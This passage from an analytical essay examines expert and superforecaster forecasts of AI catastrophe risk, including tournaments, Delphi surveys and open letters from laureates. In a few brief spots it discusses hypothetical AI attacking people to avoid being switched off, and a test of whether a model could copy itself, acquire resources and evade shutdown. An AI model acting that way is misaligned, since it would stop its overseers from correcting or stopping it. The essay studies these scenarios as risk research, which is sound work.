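The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear or climate risks or in long-run dangers in general. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Hundreds of people applied, and the organisers chose experts by their publications and work history. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long counted AI among the greatest dangers.

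Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read other teams' arguments. They also had to explain their forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

Organisers can reward accurate forecasts about 2024, but they can't wait until 2100 to reward forecasts about that year. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best got the highest scores. This is meant to encourage participants to study the evidence carefully, because they have to guess what a careful group will conclude, but they can also score well by knowing the group's prejudices.

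Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates as they stood at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT:

| Harm caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
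| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but the gap is less than three percentage points. Karger says the decision determines which comparison matters. An official who multiplies the probability by eight billion lives gets 240 million expected deaths using the experts' estimate and about 30 million using the superforecasters'. For an official who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5%, the experts' estimate of 12% is far above the limit and the superforecasters' 2.13% is below it.

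The groups disagreed less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on such risks, and they did so only in the survey after the tournament.

Experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about AI's abilities than about its consequences. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave only 2 to 3%. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined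 as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. On these figures, a superforecaster who was certain that such AI was coming would still have been less worried about extinction than the experts were before they made that assumption.

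Participants who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves. More worried participants replied that a system might attack people to stop them from switching it off, and that it might need to succeed only once.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of such argument. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because they ran little risk of embarrassment on distant questions. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants later said that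 views changed little because the experts and superforecasters were already tired from months of work when they met, and because nobody had to post in the discussions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

In each group, the 20% with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates than the rest. The superforecasters in this top 20% put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the AI experts put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all the AI experts. This is the closest the tournament came to weighting people by performance, but it is a weak reason to prefer the lower figures, because only five AI experts were in the top 20%. Also, superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them know each other and have discussed forecasts together for years.

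The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the institute also asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Wording probably affects superforecasters and experts much less, because superforecasters are used to small probabilities and many of the experts already had a number in mind. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between superforecasters and experts.

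### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It describes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
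|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts, but how strongly depends on whether they count as four pieces of evidence or one. The experts gave the olympiad result a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did, and for the other three results the ratios were 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally and treated the four results as independent would multiply the ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. If they count as only one independent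 result, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

On the climate technology questions, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. A general tendency to expect progress in one's own field would produce both results, so the AI questions alone are not good evidence that the AI experts understood their subject better.

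Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. A laureate who has never followed AI might forecast it like a superforecaster or like these members of the public, and an official can't tell which from the prize.

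Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat predicting no change but not enough to beat extending the trend.

### What this does to calibration weights

The institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had expected an unclear result. He told Rodriguez and Harris that short-range questions are about specific indicators, such as spending on the largest AI models, whereas long-run risk depends on how technology, regulation and society affect one another over decades.

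This is bad news for anyone who hopes that the Classical Model, or any other method that weights people by test scores, will settle the dispute about AI risk. The effect of weights on a panel's average follows from a short formula:

weighted average = equal-weight average + r × v × s

Weighting the experts on a panel changes their average estimate by r × s × v, where r is the correlation between the experts' weights and their risk estimates, s is the standard deviation of the estimates, and v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by the average weight. If r is zero, weighting doesn't change the average. Suppose a panel's estimates average 5% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and v is 1. Then a correlation of 0.15 would raise the average to 6.2%, and a correlation of −0.15 would lower it to 3.8%.

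Weighting can also make the result less stable, because the Classical Model often gives all the weight to one expert. If accuracy on the test is unrelated to views on catastrophe, the official then gets the estimate of one expert chosen more or less at random. With the same spread of 8 points, that estimate would typically differ from the average of the wider group of experts by 8 points, while the equal-weight average of ten experts would typically differ from it by about 2.5.

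But the tournament was too small to show that the true correlation is zero. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.15 to 0.15. For a group of 30 AI experts, the range would be about -0.36 to 0.36. In the example above, a correlation of 0.36 in either direction would be enough to move the average from 5% to 2% or 8%.

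Those limits also hold only if the scores measured skill precisely, and 38 questions are too few for that. Luck in the scores makes any real correlation look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. Most of the questions also weren't about AI. Skill at forecasting carbon capture may relate differently to good judgment about AI catastrophe than skill at forecasting AI does, and one overall score combines the two.

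The next large batch of questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, but they won't show whose forecasts of extinction by 2100 were more accurate.

### The adversarial collaboration

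*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a different approach that the Forecasting Research Institute tried in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed much more strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The two sides spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

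At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the other side's arguments. The organisers chose people for their disagreement, so these medians don't show what AI experts or superforecasters in general believe.

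Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't seem to explain it either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points.

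That crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. If it did happen, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. These figures imply that if it didn't, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%, so the outcome they thought far more likely would barely change their view.

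The two sides agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a large fall in well-being. The sceptics put the chance of such an outcome at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

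The two groups also started from different views of history. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that. One suggested that people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on long arguments, because there are no past examples to point to. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough.

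The second reader has a point, but sceptics could also have bad reasons for not changing their minds. Their records come mostly from questions about the next year or two, where assuming that little will change is usually right. In 2022 the same habit led superforecasters to give a 2.3% chance to an olympiad result that AI achieved three years later. An official can't tell from the collaboration whether the sceptics were rejecting a weak argument or relying on a rule of thumb that no longer works.

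### Newer panels on AI progress

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. Even so, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

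The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers an April and May survey on when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This time the term meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

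The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster also said 80%, and expected it in 2047. Quoting 2050 alone overstates the experts' forecast, because that year assumes the event happens this century. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't pass 50% until later in the 2050s.

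In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did, but on this survey they expected it slightly sooner. They predicted that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Experts predicted 2030 and the public 2037. The comparison with 2022 is loose because the definitions and the people have changed. But among panel members who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's overall impact about twice as much as experts did.

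Both groups may still have underestimated how fast AI was improving. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human about an hour and a half. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that to rise to about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

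The June report has no estimate of the risk of extinction or catastrophe. In it, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. These answers are compatible with a high estimate of risk, because someone who gives AI an 85% chance of doing good and a 10% chance of disaster would answer "positive" and still be very worried.

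Forecasts of what other people will say can be misread as forecasts of what will happen. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of one early result after the blogger titotal pointed out a mistake about such a question. Suppose panel members predict that 25% of their colleagues will one day describe AI progress as rapid. They could be almost certain that progress will be moderate, and also certain that a quarter of their colleagues will disagree, so their answer doesn't mean they give rapid progress a 25% chance.

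The institute has also begun to study economists, one group of eminent outsiders, separately. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists are the domain experts on wages and growth, so their answers to those questions are more useful to an official than a famous economist's remarks about extinction.

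### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A survey of AI experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues produced some of the highest published probabilities of catastrophe. It also found that users and the public are the most exposed to AI's dangers. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

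Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a policy institute or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They did not have to pass a forecasting test. Some were invited and others nominated themselves. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America.

The study divided AI risk into 24 kinds, and experts rated those they said they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. If companies and governments took no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These were the five they rated most severe overall:

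| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

With practical, cost-effective precautions, the first two fell to about 12%, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

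These numbers are far higher than the 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030 that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, but most of the difference may come from the definitions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study required only a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. COVID-19 killed several million people, and a single very destructive hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in losses. An expert could therefore give 20% to a Delphi catastrophe and 0.35% to a tournament one without contradiction.

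The 24 risks can also overlap, so it would be a mistake to combine them as if they were independent. One large cyberattack, for example, could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition at once. Eighteen independent 10% chances would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't assess that overall probability.

The researchers describe their experts as risk specialists, "not forecasters with a track record of accurate predictions". They wanted people who could tell 24 technical risks apart, and accepted that these experts' probabilities might be less well calibrated than forecasters'. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and experts who rate only their own specialty may be most worried about that specialty.

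Overreliance on AI came eighth when all of Saeri and colleagues' experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list, but twentieth when those who said they knew about each risk rated its severity. In at least this case, the specialists were less worried than everyone else, so the bias doesn't always run in the direction that Saeri and colleagues feared.

### The IDEA protocol and its use in risk models

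Some researchers who build quantitative models of AI risk collect expert estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first study a question and answer it privately. They then see everyone's answers, usually without names, and discuss why the answers differ. Finally, they answer again in private, and the organisers combine these second answers, usually with an equally weighted average. For a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Burgman and colleagues' workshops worked in much the same way.

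Suppose a modeller wants to know how much AI adds to the danger of cyberattacks on hospitals. The modeller needs to know how many criminal groups try, how often each one tries, what share of attempts succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Hospital records may supply some of these numbers. The modeller asks experts to estimate the others, once for attackers with ordinary tools and once for attackers with a particular AI model. The difference between the two results is the risk the AI model adds.

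The discussion is useful mainly because experts often answer different questions without realising it. In an invented example, five experts put the share of successful attempts at 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60%, which averages 21%. They then discover that the fifth was thinking of hospitals that never update their software. In the second round they say 5, 10, 10, 15 and 15%, and the average falls to 11%. But a confident speaker can also talk the group out of a correct answer, and the organisers can't tell from the second round which has happened. They could find out by including calibration questions, and could use the scores as weights if the experts differ greatly.

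The protocol works best for a narrow question like this one, where every expert can picture the same event. It is less useful for estimating the chance that AI will escape human control, because the experts may share the same blind spots and have no data to correct them.

Some researchers doubt that a single probability is the right thing to ask for. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain why. Suppose you know that one of its six sides has a star and that three others might. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say 1/6, since you are sure of only one side. If they ask whether a star could come up, you could say 4/6. The gap between the two numbers comes from not knowing which of the other three sides have stars.

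CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind, and recommends mathematical methods that report both numbers, called belief and plausibility. These would help an official distinguish between two experts who both answer "10%" when one means that the evidence supports something between 8 and 12%, and the other means that it barely constrains the answer. But if a rule is worth adopting only when the risk is above 5%, a range from 1 to 40% doesn't settle the matter, and the official must still choose how cautious to be about the unknown part.

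### Who was tested

None of these panels weighted its members by their answers to calibration questions. Any panel that required evidence of accuracy used it only to decide whom to admit, then weighted all its members equally.

| Panel | How members got in | Evidence of accuracy required | How organisers combined the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Earlier forecasting record | Yes, mostly on short-range politics and economics | Median |
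| 2022 tournament, experts | Publications and work history | No | Median |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | Strong disagreement about AI risk | Only for the superforecasters | Median of each side |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Standing in AI science, industry, policy or economics, or a forecasting record | Only for the superforecasters | Medians and averages |
| 2025 Delphi study | Two years in a relevant job, or three research contributions | No | Average |

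Relying on superforecasters is a crude form of performance weighting, since it gives full weight to people who did well on earlier questions and none to the rest. But those questions were mostly about politics and economics, and Karger points out that most forecasting research uses events with a true probability between 20% and 80%. That research provides little evidence of how well anyone can distinguish a risk of 0.4% from one of 3%. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, because both could be too high or too low.

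The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could soon provide evidence for how to weight people's judgments about AI capabilities, because its members keep answering questions about AI and some of the correct answers become known within months.

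## What open letters from eminent signatories show

Forecasting panels ask each member for a number, whereas the organisers of an open letter write a text and then look for people willing to sign it, so people can only agree or stay silent. Since 2023, organisers have collected the signatures of many Nobel laureates this way, along with those of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics.

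### Who signed what

The best-known letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from May 2023, is a single sentence. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. The centre lists some as AI scientists, including Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and others as "other notable figures", including Bill Gates, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is in the second group. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

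In October 2025, Prince Harry signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates. The signatories include the AI researchers Hinton and Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the actor Stephen Fry. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

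Economists published their own letter on 13 July 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists 16 Nobel laureates among more than 200 signatories, though Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026) counts 15. The signatories think AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. In the letter, which doesn't mention extinction, they call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this and build institutions that steer AI towards helping people.

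In the same week, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer residence, to discuss AI and nuclear war. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that they included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates then signed the Rome Declaration. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) names two of the signers, the peace prize winners Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese doctor.

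In *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly call for a treaty to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and for nuclear states to lower their alert levels. They also want governments to make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI possible, and to forbid AI systems from improving themselves automatically unless somebody can monitor and stop them. They give no probability for any of the dangers.

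The Fields medallists published their declaration on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They object that AI companies treat such problems as a race, while mathematicians solve them to understand something. They see this as part of a wider problem that affects "the whole of society" (quoted in Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). More than 7,000 people signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

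Five days later, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president about the danger AI poses to humanity. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and states that none of them has significant involvement with AI companies. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reports that they wanted the society to call the situation an emergency.

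Most of these letters combine claims that some signatories know a lot about with claims that take them outside their fields:

| Letter | Claims inside some signatories' fields | Claims outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | AI could become capable enough to be a serious danger (AI scientists) | The danger deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war |
| Superintelligence call, 2025 | Nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely (AI scientists) | Governments should ban it |
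| We Must Act Now, 2026 | More powerful AI could transform jobs, growth and living standards | AI may become radically more powerful within ten years |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Nuclear launch decisions, alert levels and treaties (nuclear experts, some peace laureates) | Self-improving AI and the pace of its development |
| Fields medallists, 2026 | What mathematicians gain from working on problems | The rest of society faces the same conflict |
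| Royal Society Fellows, 2026 | AI has become much better at mathematics in a few months | This endangers humanity |

Most of what the economists' letter says about jobs and growth follows only if AI becomes radically more powerful. The signatories from AI companies know more than the laureates about whether that will happen, but they have a stake in the answer.

The Fellows' letter contains the best first-hand evidence. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that the leading models went from the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions in three months. Mathematicians can judge this without relying on AI companies' claims. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, writes that they can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying.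 He is right about the speed. But skill at mathematics doesn't show that a system would turn on its makers, or that nobody could stop it, and the Fellows have no special evidence about either.

### People who did not sign

Eminent people have also publicly rejected these letters. The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded to "We Must Act Now" with "You must be kidding". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes him saying he is glad that no policymaker steered the development of the steam engine, and blaming those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. But Cochrane grants that AI might have big effects and could bring risks. He roughly agrees with what the signatories say about AI but rejects their advice, so an official would be wrong to count him as judging the risk to be low.

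Counting everyone who didn't sign the Fields medallists' declaration as unworried would be just as wrong. Timothy Gowers, a medallist, agreed with much of it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers 2026), he explains that he found it too close to saying that mathematicians ought to value understanding above solving problems, when many good mathematicians do the opposite. Jacob Tsimerman, who is probably more worried than most of the signatories, didn't sign either. Right after receiving his own medal that summer, he had announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone.

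Terence Tao supported the Fellows' letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with AI companies. This restriction protects the Fellows from being accused of repeating the industry's publicity, but it also excludes people who know the models well.

Some people do refuse to sign because they think the danger is smaller than the signatories do. LeCun, for example, did not sign the 2023 statement, though Hinton and Bengio did. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, dismisses some who issue such warnings as "naive ideologues".

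### What a signature is evidence of

A person who signs a letter probably thinks the text is roughly true, or at least that publishing it will do some good. They may also trust the organiser or want to be listed with the other signatories. Organisers can make signing easier with wording that people with very different beliefs can accept. Axios attributes the broad agreement on "We Must Act Now" to the organisers keeping it "tight and vague".

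Signatories can interpret the word "steer," for example, in different ways. Daron Acemoglu signed because he wants to redirect AI away from the current pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which he considers an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and Sarah Friar, the finance chief of OpenAI, signed the same sentence, though their companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2026) offers another interpretation of the letter, as an admission by economists that they lack the information they need.

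The 2023 statement is vague about probability. Gowers points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. Somebody who puts the whole risk at 0.1% could therefore sign the statement in good conscience, as could somebody who puts it at 30%.

Selection also matters, because readers see who signed but seldom learn who else was invited. Suppose a profession has 20,000 members. If 5% of them share a worry, 1,000 people would be willing to sign a letter about it, and if 50% share it, 10,000 would. An organiser could find 200 signatories in either case, so the 200 names barely help readers tell which is true. Signatures from a small group are more informative. Fewer than seventy people have won the Fields Medal, so 25 signatories are a large share of the living winners,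 and good evidence of what top mathematicians think about the use of AI in mathematics.

Views can also go unpublished. In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation about extinction risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had wanted a well-known scientist to question him, but the recording never came out. Gowers suspects this was because he didn't take the danger very seriously at the time and had only beginner's objections, though there were also problems with the sound.

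Bayes' rule, which the chemist and the bridge illustrated earlier, shows how far a letter should move an official. Suppose the official considers two possibilities. In one, the risk is high, and AI has a 20% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. In the other, the risk is low, at 1%. The official gives the high-risk possibility a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then a letter appears. If eminent people would publish such a letter 60% of the time when the risk is high and 40% of the time when it is low, the letter is 1.5 times as likely under high risk:

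1/9 × 1.5 = 1.5/9, which is a probability of 1.5/10.5, or about 14%

The official's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 2.9% to 3.7%. The letter is some evidence of risk, but it changes the estimate only slightly despite its front-page coverage.

The result depends on the ratio of 1.5, which nobody has measured. If organisers could always find enough famous names, the ratio would be 1 and the official should stay at 10%. A ratio of 3 would take the official to 25%. That is more plausible for the first scientists to speak up, when colleagues might laugh at them, than for someone who signs after thousands of others.

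An official who treats a letter as evidence of high risk should also treat the absence of one as evidence against it. With these numbers, the probability of high risk should have fallen from 10% to about 7% if no letter had appeared. People rarely make that adjustment, because nobody reports that economists haven't written a letter.

### How many opinions a long list contains

Extra names add little to an open letter when the signatories read the same books, talk to the same colleagues and follow the same news, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. A letter with 200 names would be much stronger evidence than one with 16 if the signatories had formed their opinions separately.

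Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Suppose n people each estimate something, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each person's error has variance v, the average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent ones has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. The group counts as n independent people when r is 0 and as one person when r is 1.

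With 200 signatories and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 200/60.7, or about 3.3. The table shows what happens with other numbers:

| Signatories | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 42 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many people sign a letter, the effective number of independent judgments can never exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation between the signatories' judgments. "We Must Act Now" grew from about 200 signatories to nearly 2,000 within days, and at a correlation of 0.3 the later signatories would add almost nothing to the effective number.

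Treating signatures as independent can greatly overstate the evidence they provide. Suppose each signature is only 1.02 times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. An official who starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high, and treats 200 signatures as independent, would multiply the odds by 1.02 two hundred times and reach 85%. If the official instead counted them as 3.3 independent signatures, the probability would rise to a little under 11%.

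The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and real signatories are not all equally alike. A letter signed by two groups that learned about the danger in unrelated ways is stronger evidence than a letter signed by one group of the same total size. If 100 mathematicians and 100 nuclear engineers had correlations of 0.3 within each group and none between them, they would count as about 6.5 people instead of 3.3. An official should therefore count the separate sources of evidence behind a letter before counting its signatories.

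News reports show where the opinions in some of these letters came from. The Fields medallists' declaration came from a week of discussion among the 25 themselves, who thought the matter too urgent to wait for wider consultation, according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The laureates in Rome first heard presentations by experts. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that the participants included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brian Schmidt, a physics laureate, said that bringing the groups together had "clarified the risk". That is a sensible way for a physicist to learn about AI, but an official who has already listened to the companies' researchers will hear some of the same evidence again from the laureates.

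Gowers has been more open than most signatories about how he formed his views. He is not an expert on extinction risk, and until recently he worried more about climate change, though he knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him. Tsimerman then invited him to advise a new institute for AI safety, and another mathematician gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner, which he read within a day. He writes that even his own thoughts on extinction "are likely to be standard thoughts" that many others have had, whereas he reached his views on AI in mathematics largely independently.

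The letters also share signatories. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed both the 2023 statement and the 2025 call. Erik Brynjolfsson signed the 2023 statement and then helped to organise "We Must Act Now". An official who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of the six letters would raise a 10% estimate to 56%, even though some signatories are the same and several of the letters are not about catastrophe.

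### Followers and famous names

Goldman's essay on how novices should choose between experts describes an extreme case of dependence, in which a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. They are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Goldman does not think every follower is like this. A follower who would have noticed and objected to at least some of the guru's mistakes adds a little evidence by agreeing.

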